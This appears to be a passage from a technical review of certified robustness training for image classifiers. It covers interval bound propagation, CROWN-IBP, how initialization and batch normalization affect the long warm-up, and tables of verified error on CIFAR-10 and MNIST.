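Shi and colleagues attribute the need for a long warm-up to two problems. In an untrained network, interval bounds widen so much from layer to layer that the worst-case outputs carry almost no information about the image. Training then tends to narrow the bounds by switching neurons off, which leaves fewer active neurons for classification.

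### How much one layer widens the bounds

The difference gain is the average width of the pre-ReLU bounds in one layer divided by the same average in the previous layer. A gain of 1 means the average width stays the same from one layer to the next. The formula follows from how an affine layer and a ReLU each change an interval.

Suppose a neuron has n inputs, a number known as its fan-in, and the intervals of those inputs have widths d₁ to dₙ. The neuron's own interval then has the width

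|w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂ + … + |wₙ|dₙ

The bias moves both bounds equally, so it doesn't change the interval's width. If the weights are independent of the input widths, this sum averages n × E|W| × (average input width), where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

The ReLU then halves the average width. For example, a neuron with bounds [−0.1, 0.3] would have bounds [−0.3, 0.1] if every weight feeding it had the opposite sign, and with symmetric random weights the two cases are equally likely. The ReLU turns these intervals into [0, 0.3] and [0, 0.1], so their average width falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The same happens with any such pair because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which means the two widths after the ReLU add up to one original width.

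Together, the two steps give

difference gain = (n ÷ 2) × E|W|

The derivation assumes a plain feedforward network without batch normalization, whose weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero. The assumption about the weights holds only before training, because after a single update they depend on the data and on each other.

Ordinary initialization methods make this gain large because they are designed to keep the network's signals at a stable size. A sum of n terms with random signs grows roughly as √n, because many of the terms cancel, so these methods draw weights of about 1/√n. Interval widths add up without cancellation, so with n weights of that size, the gain grows as √n.

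Shi and colleagues measured the gain over 100 random draws, at four fan-ins that occur in CNN-7:

| Initialization | Formula | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | √n ÷ 4 | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | √n ÷ √(2π) | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Orthogonal | – | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | √n ÷ √π | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
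| Kaiming, uniform | √6 × √n ÷ 4 | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |

The last formula differs from the published one. Shi and colleagues give the gain as √3 × √n ÷ 4, and Wang repeats this, but at a fan-in of 32,768 that formula gives 78.4, while the measured gain is 110.85. Kaiming initialization gives the weights a variance of 2/n. A uniform distribution with that variance runs from −√(6/n) to √(6/n), so E|W| is √(6/n) ÷ 2 and the gain is √6 × √n ÷ 4, which fits all four measurements. The published formula would be correct for a variance of 1/n. The error doesn't affect the measured gains, which are correct.

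Shi and colleagues label the first row "Xavier (uniform)". PyTorch, the software library they used, draws default weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. These weights have a third of the variance of those in the Gaussian Xavier row, so the gains are lower.

### Multiplying the gains through CNN-7

The gains multiply from layer to layer. With PyTorch's default weights and no batch normalization, the average width in CNN-7 grows between the first convolution and the hidden fully connected layer by a factor of

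6.00 × 6.00 × 8.48 × 8.48 × 45.25 ≈ 117,000

The fully connected layer contributes most because each of its neurons takes all 32,768 outputs of the last convolution as input. The product is about 1.2 million with orthogonal initialization, which Gowal and colleagues used, and about 10 million with uniform Kaiming initialization.

The next table shows the width of the bounds from the image to the class scores in a network with default weights, at ε = 8/255 and with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first convolution widens the bounds by a factor of 2.60 rather than 1.30 because the image has not passed through a ReLU, which would halve the widths.

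| Layer | Fan-in | Growth | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | – | – | 0.063 |
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 2.60 | 0.16 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 0.98 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 5.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 50 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 420 |
| Hidden fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 19,000 |
| Output | 512 | 5.66 | 108,000 |

In the worst case these bounds allow, every wrong class scores about 108,000 higher than the correct one, so the certified loss is also about 108,000. Bounding the differences between class scores directly would reduce this by only about a third. At the full radius, collapsing to the same output for every input would therefore cut an untrained network's certified loss from about 108,000 to 2.30.

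Shi and colleagues offer one training result as support for the theory. When they gave plain IBP Kaiming weights instead of the default ones, verified error on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.01% to 68.07%. This is weak evidence about starting widths because their baseline had batch normalization after every hidden layer, which divides out most of the difference in weight scale before training begins. The scale of the weights also affects how fast they change in training, which could explain the one-point gap.

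### Why a small radius helps

In an untrained network, the expected interval width in every layer is proportional to ε. If ε were 108,000 times smaller than its target, the class scores in the example would have intervals about 1 wide. For a network that gives all ten classes equal scores, the certified loss would be about 3.24, compared with an ordinary loss of 2.30. Training could reduce a loss of that size by learning to recognise images as well as by narrowing the bounds.

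No practical linear ramp stays in that range for long. Even the 1,600-epoch ramp that Gowal and colleagues used would pass the value with its first update. The smoothed 80-epoch ramp would take about two epochs to reach that value because it starts as a fourth power.

The κ schedule gives some further protection. Suppose κ falls from 1 to 0 over the ramp while the network's weights stay at their starting values. When the ramp is 0.1% complete, the certified loss is about 108, but it is multiplied by only 0.001, so it adds about 0.11 to the objective. At 1%, the loss and its multiplier are each ten times larger, so the loss adds about 11.

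The weights need to have changed by the time ε reaches its full value. The width of the output intervals is the width of the input intervals multiplied by the network's total growth factor. Training can lower this factor while the schedule raises ε. A ramp is slow enough if the factor falls about as fast as ε rises.

Shi and colleagues found that the factor can fall quickly. In a CNN-7 with batch normalization, the logarithm of the growth from input to last layer was 16.29 after the first epoch and fell to 11.90 within the next few. If these are natural logarithms, the growth fell from about 12 million to about 150,000. A long ramp repeats this adjustment at one radius after another until the weights suit the target radius. This is the search for better initial weights mentioned earlier, and each of its steps takes as much computation as a step of the training it prepares for. The obvious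 alternative is to start with weights whose difference gain is 1, as Shi and colleagues later did.

### Overestimated or truly wide?

Wide bounds could mean that IBP is inaccurate or that the outputs of an untrained network really vary that much. Mao and colleagues distinguish between the two by measuring tightness, which they define as the true width divided by the IBP width.

They first consider two affine layers with random Gaussian weights and no ReLU between them. If the hidden layer has n neurons, each input reaches each output along n paths. The true effect of an input is the sum of n contributions with random signs, which grows as √n. IBP adds up the same contributions with their signs removed, so its estimate grows in proportion to n. For large n, the ratio of the average widths is

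tightness ≈ √(π ÷ 2n)

With 500 hidden neurons this is 0.056, so IBP overestimates the width about 18 times.

A ReLU between the layers switches off about half of the paths, which raises the tightness by a factor that approaches √2 as the layer gets wider. In simulations on MNIST, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with a theoretical 1.414. The tightness at 500 neurons is still only about 0.08.

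With the ReLU included, the tightness is about √(π/n), which is exactly the reciprocal of the gain for Gaussian Kaiming weights. They match because Kaiming initialization keeps signals at a constant size and, for very small boxes, also keeps the true width roughly constant from one layer to the next. All of the measured gain in that row is therefore error that IBP introduces.

Rescaling the weights can't remove this error. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes the true width and the IBP width by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. An initialization with a difference gain of 1 keeps the certified loss from exploding, but its bounds are still as loose relative to the true width. Training has to change the pattern of the weights to tighten them.

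### Width, depth and compounding error

Interval bounds loosen faster with depth than with width. For a network of L affine layers without ReLUs, Mao and colleagues prove that the starting tightness is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. The two-layer value for 500 neurons is 0.056, so seven layers with at least 500 neurons each would have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. In tests on untrained versions of CNN-7, with and without ReLUs, tightness fell as a power of width but exponentially with depth.

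Numerical analysts call this compounding the wrapping effect, and Morawiecki and colleagues mention it as a reason training very deep networks at a fixed ε may fail. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give a small example in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, a study of networks that process long sequences. At each step, their system rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees and shortens it by 15%. A box with upright sides has to grow to contain a rotated box, and here that growth outweighs the shortening, so the interval widths increase by 20% at every step. After ten steps, the box is six times wider, even though the pair has shrunk to about a fifth of its original length.

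IBP training counteracts this looseness. Mao and colleagues prove that a small step which reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation cannot reduce tightness, if the network has no ReLUs and the bounds meet further conditions on how they respond to the weights. They formalized all their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

The conditions for perfect tightness show how much training has to change a network. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, IBP is exact for every box only if all the paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign. If the network has d inputs and d outputs, and none of its weights or combined effects is zero, then only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its input–output table can be chosen freely, and those determine the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

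Depth also affects how well IBP can certify a trained network. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers, the depth of CNN-7, and then fell. A deeper network should be able to fit the training set better, so they attribute the fall to the stronger restrictions that tight bounds place on its weights.

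Making the network wider helped, though less with each increase. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose steadily as the width grew from half to sixteen times the usual size. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width of CNN-7 raised plain IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255, but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

Wider layers therefore make the starting bounds looser but still tend to help the finished network. One reason is that a narrow layer forces many inputs to share the same neurons, and IBP does not track how they were combined. Mao and colleagues show this for a linear layer that compresses high-dimensional data into k numbers and then expands it again. Even if the data points are recovered exactly, the IBP interval widths grow in proportion to k, while the true widths grow only as √k. A layer as wide as the data could pass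 every value through unchanged, without widening the intervals.

### Why training switches neurons off

A network can also avoid conflicting paths by removing them. For a given image and radius, a ReLU neuron is inactive if its upper bound before the ReLU is at most zero, so it outputs zero everywhere in the box. It is active if its lower bound is at least zero, and unstable if its bounds lie on both sides of zero.

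An inactive neuron's output interval is [0, 0], so it passes on no width and causes no error. An active neuron passes on its full width, and the next layer treats its value as independent of all the others. Shi and colleagues argue that this difference biases IBP training towards inactive neurons. In the two-input classifier from the first section, for example, switching off one hidden neuron lowered the certified loss without changing the ordinary loss.

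Widening an interval anywhere in the network can never lower an image's certified loss, so gradient descent on this loss tends to lower upper bounds and raise lower bounds. For an unstable neuron, only the upper bound affects the loss, because the ReLU replaces the negative lower bound with zero and would still do so after a small increase.

The certified loss can thus move an unstable neuron towards zero but not away from it. Once the upper bound reaches zero, the neuron's gradient for that image also becomes zero. The neuron can then recover only through other images or changes in earlier layers.

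Almost every neuron is under this pressure at the start. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in a normally trained network, while most were inactive in a network trained with IBP.

Shi and colleagues report the proportions of inactive and active neurons in a CNN-7 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 epochs. Without batch normalization, 90.57% of neurons were inactive and 7.37% were active, which leaves about 2% unstable. This network already had their new initialization and added loss terms, so those changes alone did not prevent the imbalance. Adding batch normalization reduced the inactive share to 75.90%.

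The imbalance also depends on the kind of bounds. CROWN-IBP's linear bounds are exact for active neurons as well as inactive ones, so switching neurons off during training helps less. Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP training left about 19% of neurons active even without their additions to the loss, more than their improved version of IBP left active with them.

Shorter ramps make the imbalance worse. When Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 with plain IBP and two ramp lengths, the shorter ramp left more neurons inactive. They don't explain why, but the gradients suggest a reason. At a small ε the intervals are narrow, so fewer of them include zero, and active neurons can still move in either direction. A slow ramp gives the network time to make useful neurons safely active before the intervals widen. If ε rises quickly, many of those neurons become unstable together, and the certified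 loss can then only push them down. Two ramp lengths are too few to show how slow a ramp must be to avoid this.

### Do inactive neurons do any harm?

According to Lyu and colleagues, inactive neurons can block the gradients of both the ordinary and the certified loss, which may stop parts of the network from learning, and can limit what the network can represent, because most of its internal values are zero.

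To test whether this matters, the team replaced the ReLU with a function that is flat, or nearly flat, at both ends. A neuron can then become insensitive to small changes at a high output as well as near zero. They trained the large DeepMind network with plain IBP on the usual long schedule and compared the results with published ones for ReLU:

| Test radius | Activation | Standard error | Verified error |
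|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | ReLU | 39.22% | 55.19% |
| 2/255 | Flat at both ends | 34.17% | 47.84% |
| 8/255 | ReLU | 58.43% | 70.81% |
| 8/255 | Flat at both ends | 55.28% | 67.26% |

Both errors fell at both radii. Many neurons still settled near zero, but a considerable number settled at the upper end, where they still contributed to the output. The new function has an extra adjustable parameter for each neuron, so part of the gain may come from that flexibility. A simpler change, a ReLU with a slight slope below zero, also lets gradients through and reduced verified error to 52.02% and 69.05%.

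Having many inactive neurons is not always a bad sign, though. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods by the share of neurons that an unperturbed image activates. In an ordinary MNIST network that share was 42.99%, so most neurons are off for a given image even without certified training. A neuron that is off for one image may be on for another.

Two newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, they switched off more neurons than IBP but had higher accuracy on unperturbed images and higher certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP, which had difficulty maintaining accuracy on unperturbed images. The benchmark paper suggests that a good method keeps as many neurons active as the task requires, and that the total number matters less.

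On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods tested in the benchmark kept more neurons in use at the larger radius. Plain IBP still had this problem even with Shi and colleagues' fixes. Because dead neurons are hard to revive, the benchmark paper recommends further work on the warm-up.

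## Can tighter bounds during the ramp-up replace a long one?

Tighter bounds have not proved a reliable substitute for raising ε slowly over a long ramp-up. Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to use them until the network has adapted, since interval bounds may be too loose for an untrained network. CROWN-IBP made training more stable and lowered verified error, but its best early results still took 3,200 epochs, and its faster version did worse than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 schedules of 70 and 160 epochs.

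### Two kinds of bounds in one loss

CROWN-IBP starts with an ordinary IBP pass, which gives every hidden neuron an interval. It then works backwards from the output to the input using linear bounds, as in CROWN, an earlier verification method. A linear lower bound is a weighted sum of the input values, plus a constant, that the output never falls below.

To build this sum, the backward pass replaces each ReLU with straight lines. The lines are exact for active and inactive neurons. For an unstable neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, the ReLU lies between two lines:

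αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l)

Here z is the neuron's value before the ReLU, and α is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. A lower bound on the output uses the lower line for neurons that increase the output and the upper line for neurons that decrease it.

In the two-input network from the first section, at ε = 0.1, the first hidden neuron has bounds [−0.2, 0.2] and counts negatively towards the output. Its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. The second neuron is active, so it equals x₁ + x₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

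output ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

The linear bound is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0.7. IBP gave a lower bound of 0.6, and the true minimum is 0.8. The linear bound halves that error because the two contributions of x₁ appear in the same formula and partly cancel.

CROWN runs a backward pass like this for every hidden neuron, which is far too slow for training a large network. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden bounds from IBP and runs the backward pass only to compare the correct class with each other class. Ten classes require nine comparisons, so in theory CROWN-IBP needs up to nine times as much computation as IBP. In practice, whole training runs took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long, partly because CROWN-IBP needs the backward pass only during the ramp-up.

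A weight β mixes the two lower bounds on the correct class's lead:

lead used in the loss = β · (linear bound) + (1 − β) · (interval bound)

β falls steadily from 1 to 0 while ε rises to its target, and from then on the network trains on interval bounds alone. The average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so the certified loss remains an upper limit on the worst-case loss throughout.

With its original weights, the two-input classifier has a true lead of at least 0.3 − 2ε. The linear bound gives 0.3 − 3ε and IBP gives 0.3 − 4ε. Halfway up a ramp to ε = 0.1, ε is 0.05, so the linear bound is 0.15 and the IBP bound is 0.1. β is 1/2 at that point, so the loss uses their average, a lead of 0.125.

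### Why phase the linear bounds out?

Linear bounds should help most at the start of training, when intervals overestimate the true widths by the largest factors. IBP training then makes the intervals much tighter, and by the end linear bounds can be the worse choice. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP at a radius of 0.3. Its verified error was 10.68% with interval bounds and 65.26% with CROWN's linear bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 73.34% and 82.68%.

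CROWN's bounds can be looser than IBP's because its linear relaxation can allow values that the intervals rule out. For an unstable neuron with bounds [−0.2, 0.3], CROWN's lower line falls to −0.2 at one end, while IBP's lower bound is zero because a ReLU never outputs less than zero.

Training on linear bounds throughout also seems to restrict the weights too much. Zhang and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs on a small MNIST network and tracked the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. With the convex adversarial polytope (CAP), the weights did not grow and began to shrink around ε = 0.2, while verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and verified error did not increase much. The team conjectures that linear bounds over-regularize the network at large ε.

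On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where methods based on linear bounds were already competitive with IBP, the team kept β at 1 and also used the linear bounds for testing. The largest network's verified error was 46.03%, against 55.19% for plain IBP. At 8/255, with β falling to 0, its verified error was 66.94%, against 70.81% for the best plain IBP run. Both methods trained for 3,200 epochs, so these results show the benefit of tighter bounds at a fixed training length but not whether the ramp could be shorter.

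### Ramps from 10 to 120 epochs

Zhang and colleagues tested ramp length separately, on networks small enough to train on one GPU. They trained 17 CIFAR-10 networks with ramps of 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs, and 18 MNIST networks with ramps of 10, 15, 30 and 60. They plotted the best, median and worst verified errors at each length to avoid judging the methods by one well-tuned network.

CROWN-IBP outperformed plain IBP across ramp lengths. With κ at 0 throughout, plain IBP did not converge reliably on every network when the ramp was short, especially at larger radii. The results were more mixed in an earlier version of the study, which used MNIST ramps of 10, 20, 30 and 60 epochs. Adding the ordinary loss also stabilized plain IBP on the two shortest ramps, and CROWN-IBP consistently beat every alternative only on longer ones.

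The team tabulated exact figures for its default ramps, 60 epochs on MNIST and 120 on CIFAR-10. These are the verified errors with κ at 0, in per cent, listed as best / median / worst:

| Dataset and radius | Networks | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10 small | 10.54 / 12.02 / 20.47 | 8.87 / 11.29 / 16.83 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8 medium | 10.43 / 10.83 / 11.99 | 7.46 / 8.47 / 8.57 |
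| MNIST, 0.4 | 10 small | 16.72 / 18.89 / 37.42 | 15.38 / 18.57 / 24.56 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 8 medium | 15.17 / 16.54 / 18.98 | 12.96 / 13.43 / 14.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9 small | 54.69 / 57.84 / 60.58 | 48.87 / 54.68 / 58.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 medium | 55.47 / 56.41 / 58.54 | 49.57 / 50.83 / 52.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9 small | 72.07 / 73.34 / 73.88 | 71.28 / 72.15 / 73.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8 medium | 72.75 / 73.23 / 73.82 | 70.79 / 71.61 / 72.29 |

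CROWN-IBP beats plain IBP in every cell. Among the small MNIST networks at 0.4, the medians are almost the same, but the network that plain IBP trained worst improves the most, by nearly 13 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gains are two points or less.

Plain IBP sometimes trained poorly even with a 120-epoch ramp. When κ ended at 1/2, one medium CIFAR-10 network had a verified error of 97.93% at 8/255, although its standard error was an ordinary 54.12%. The worst CROWN-IBP network in the same group had a verified error of 76.66%.

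The study doesn't isolate the effect of ramp length, because the ramp also determined when the learning rate fell. Every MNIST run lasted 100 epochs, and the learning rate halved every ten epochs once ε reached its target. If the first cut came ten epochs after the ramp, a run with a 60-epoch ramp did the equivalent of about 80 epochs at the full learning rate, while one with a 10-epoch ramp did only about 31. A network could therefore do worse with a short ramp because ε rose too fast or because the learning rate fell too early.

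On MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, the second effect was visible and worked in the opposite direction. Shorter ramps improved the larger networks. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to early stopping, since these networks overfit when trained for longer.

### Removing the cost of extra classes

The backward pass in CROWN-IBP carries a separate set of coefficients for each comparison between classes. Nine sets are manageable on CIFAR-10, but TinyImageNet has 200 classes and would need 199. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) removed this dependence on the number of classes with loss fusion. It treats the classification loss as the network's final output, so the backward pass bounds only one number.

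Xu and colleagues report that loss fusion improves training efficiency by two orders of magnitude, and they used it to train the first networks with linear bounds on TinyImageNet and a reduced-size ImageNet. Loss fusion reduces the computation per step but does not directly reduce the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they trained for 2,000 epochs and reached a verified error of 66.62%, slightly below the earlier 66.94%.

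### Worse than plain IBP on short schedules

Shi and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with plain IBP on much shorter schedules. They used loss fusion and put batch normalization after every layer for both methods. The 70-epoch schedule had a 20-epoch ramp and the 160-epoch schedule had an 80-epoch ramp. Besides CNN-7, they trained two networks with shortcut connections between layers, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt. Average verified errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

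| Network | Total epochs | Plain IBP | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 70 | 69.88% | 71.29% |
| CNN-7 | 160 | 67.01% | 69.67% |
| Wide-ResNet | 70 | 69.77% | 71.82% |
| Wide-ResNet | 160 | 67.45% | 70.07% |
| ResNeXt | 70 | 71.19% | 72.50% |
| ResNeXt | 160 | 68.28% | 71.26% |

CROWN-IBP also had higher standard errors. On CNN-7 at 160 epochs, it misclassified 58.76% of unperturbed images, compared with 53.80% for plain IBP.

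Shi and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP with loss fusion needs a longer schedule to do well. The 66.62% result after 2,000 epochs fits this, but in their own experiments CROWN-IBP fell further behind on all three networks when the ramp grew from 20 to 80 epochs. On CNN-7, its deficit widened from 1.4 to 2.7 points.

CROWN-IBP does not always do worse than IBP. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, the two methods nearly tied on CNN-7, with verified errors of 12.03% for IBP and 12.04% for CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead at 2/255, with 48.28% against 48.75%, but three points behind at 16/255. On TinyImageNet, it was 0.1 points ahead with a 10-epoch ramp and 0.5 points behind with a 20-epoch one.

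Turning loss fusion off removed most of the problem, at the price of a cost that grows with the number of classes. Shi and colleagues give these verified errors for CNN-7 on the 160-epoch schedule at 8/255:

| Method | Before adding full batch normalization | With full batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 69.2–69.4% | 67.01% |
| CROWN-IBP, no loss fusion | 68.02% | 66.93% |
| CROWN-IBP, loss fusion | 76.11% | 68.8% |

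The range for plain IBP covers networks without batch normalization and networks with it only after the convolutions. The 68.8% in the last row is lower than the five-run average of 69.67% in the main comparison, so small differences in this table may not be meaningful.

Before full batch normalization was added, CROWN-IBP without loss fusion was more than a point better than plain IBP. Afterwards the two were level, which suggests that batch normalization and tighter bounds partly solve the same problem. The 66.93% matches what Zhang and colleagues needed 3,200 epochs to reach with CROWN-IBP. But plain IBP came within a tenth of a point on the same short schedule, so tighter bounds can't explain the reduction in epochs.

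Loss fusion hurts most when training depends most on the linear bounds. With β kept at 1 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 43.61% without loss fusion and 60.44% with it.

Shi and colleagues also tried their other remedies on CROWN-IBP. Neither the initial weights with a difference gain of 1 nor the extra loss terms during the ramp changed its results significantly. They suggest that CROWN-IBP benefits less because its bounds are already tighter and it already leaves more neurons active.

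### Why tighter bounds can train worse

CROWN-IBP's difficulties are part of a wider pattern. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds, using one kind throughout each run. They scored the tightness of each kind by how many images it could certify, over a range of radii, on a network trained in the standard way, so a higher score means tighter bounds. The table gives the results for a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3.

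| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy | Loss free of jumps? | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Low |
| CROWN-IBP, β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | High |
| DeepZ (equivalent to CAP) | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | High |

IBP has the loosest bounds but got the best result. It also came first in all but one of the other tests, on four datasets. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1 reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

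Tightness can't be harmful in itself. hBox, which uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact formulas for the rest, is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. It therefore certifies every network that IBP certifies, and its best possible network is at least as good as IBP's. Training must be failing to find that network, and Jovanović and colleagues point to two obstacles.

One problem is that CROWN's bounds are discontinuous in the network's weights. CROWN's lower line for an unstable neuron has a slope of either 0 or 1, depending on which side of zero the neuron's input interval extends further. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1 for some weight w. CROWN uses the flat line when w is just below zero, which gives a lower bound of 1, and the sloping line when w is just above zero, which gives a lower bound of about 0. The true minimum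 is 1 in both cases. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't reflect such a jump.

The other obstacle is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If training shifts the first layer's weights by δ, IBP's output bounds change piecewise linearly. Under linear bounds, the upper line's slope, u ÷ (u − l), depends on δ, and each later layer adds many such fractions together. The output bounds become ratios of two polynomials, and sensitivity is an upper limit on the polynomials' degree. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the limit is 1 for IBP, 20,100 for CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1, and 60,000 for CROWN. These are worst-case figures, but high-degree functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

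Lee and colleagues had already linked rough loss surfaces to poor results, but their theory assumes a loss without jumps, so it doesn't cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP. Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps more directly by deliberately widening every IBP interval before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that jumped as the bounds moved. The versions with jumps always gave tighter bounds than the fixed one.

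At one level of widening, the fixed version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, so the benefit of its tighter bounds outweighed the harm from the jumps. A version with a thousand times as many jumps averaged 57.0%, and with slightly more widening it fell to 11.3% in every run, the accuracy a network gets by always giving the same answer.

The team also searched systematically for modified bounds without these weaknesses, but none did better than IBP. Making CROWN continuous, for example, made it looser. Training with tight DeepPoly bounds later succeeded under Gaussian loss smoothing, which supports the view that the loss surface is the main obstacle.

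These findings apply to training that uses one kind of bounds throughout. Jovanović and colleagues note that CROWN-IBP with β falling to 0 can often outperform IBP. This version shifts the loss to interval bounds as ε grows, so training at the full radius avoids both obstacles. Training may still meet them at the start of the ramp, since DeepZ's loss was already highly sensitive very early in training.

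### A new activation on the old schedule

Lyu and colleagues combined CROWN-IBP with their activation function, which is flat or nearly flat at both ends. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave a verified error of 65.08% and a standard error of 51.94%, compared with 67.09% and 55.28% for the same kind of network trained with plain IBP. Tighter bounds during the ramp therefore still helped on a long schedule, even with an activation that had already improved plain IBP.

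Both training runs still took 3,200 epochs, and the new activation increased training time by 9% for IBP and 51% for CROWN-IBP. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, where the schedule was 200 epochs with a 51-epoch ramp, CROWN-IBP's advantage shrank to 0.27 percentage points (10.61% against 10.88%).

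## Which changes to initialization, normalization and the loss shortened the schedule?

Shi and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 schedule to 160 epochs by changing the initial random weights, the use of batch normalization, and the loss during the ramp-up. CNN-7 trained this way at a radius of 8/255 reached an average verified error of 65.58%. Adding batch normalization after every hidden layer helped most, and adding two penalties to the loss helped nearly as much. The new initial weights, which follow most directly from the theory of exploding bounds, made the result slightly worse when batch normalization was the only other change.

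### Starting weights with a gain of 1

The difference gain of a layer with n inputs per neuron is (n ÷ 2) × E|W|. For normally distributed weights with mean zero and standard deviation σ, E|W| equals σ√(2/π). Setting the gain to 1 and solving for σ gives the new initialization:

σ = √(2π) ÷ n

Ordinary methods choose weights in proportion to 1/√n, so the difference between the two grows with the size of the layer. These are the values at the four fan-ins in CNN-7:

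| Fan-in n | σ, PyTorch default | σ, new | Gain, default | Gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.111 | 0.0928 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| 576 | 0.0241 | 0.00435 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,152 | 0.0170 | 0.00218 | 8.48 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 0.00319 | 0.0000765 | 45.25 | 1.00 |

The new weights are five to six times smaller than the default ones at a fan-in of 576, and about 40 times smaller in the large fully connected layer.

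With this initialization, the first convolution of an untrained CNN-7 without batch normalization still doubles the average interval width, but every later hidden layer leaves it unchanged. At ε = 8/255, the hidden layers therefore all have an average width of about 0.13. Even if the output layer keeps its default weights, the intervals for the class scores are only about 0.7 wide, and the certified loss starts at about 3, compared with 108,000 when every layer uses the default weights.

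Networks with shortcut connections need an adjustment because a shortcut adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, which also adds the widths of the two intervals. If both have the same average width, the sum is twice as wide, so Shi and colleagues halve the weights of the layer that receives it.

### A fainter signal

The new weights also shrink the ordinary activations. Activations grow more slowly with the fan-in n than interval widths do, so weights small enough to stop the intervals from growing are too small to keep the activations at their original size. Each layer multiplies the typical activation by √(π/n), which is 7.4% at a fan-in of 576 and 1% at 32,768. Between the first convolution and the hidden fully connected layer of CNN-7, the typical activation shrinks by a factor of about seven million.

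An untrained network with these weights and no normalization therefore gives almost the same scores to every image. Its certified loss is low for the same reason a collapsed network's is. Wang also warns that a gain much smaller than 1 makes the signal vanish.

The initialization rescales the weights, which makes the intervals narrower but no more accurate. Mao and colleagues describe this accuracy, or tightness, as "orthogonal" to the interval width that Shi and colleagues control, meaning that one can change without the other.

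The effect of the initialization also fades quickly in wide layers. *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues' benchmark of certified training methods, uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005. Adam's first update moves nearly every weight by almost exactly the learning rate. In the large fully connected layer, that is more than six times the typical starting weight, and it raises the layer's gain from 1 to about 8. In a convolution with a fan-in of 576, the same update changes the gain by less than 1%, but with one warm-up epoch on CIFAR-10, 391 updates take place before ε rises above zero.

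The initialization can keep the bounds from exploding at the first step, but something else has to control them during the ramp-up and restore the signal.

### Normalizing with clean statistics

Batch normalization does the second job. For each neuron (or, in a convolutional layer, each filter), it computes the mean and standard deviation of the values across a batch, and then transforms each value h as follows:

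normalized value = γ × (h − mean) ÷ (standard deviation) + β

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training. γ starts at 1 and β at 0, so at first every neuron's values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This β is unrelated to the weight β in CROWN-IBP.

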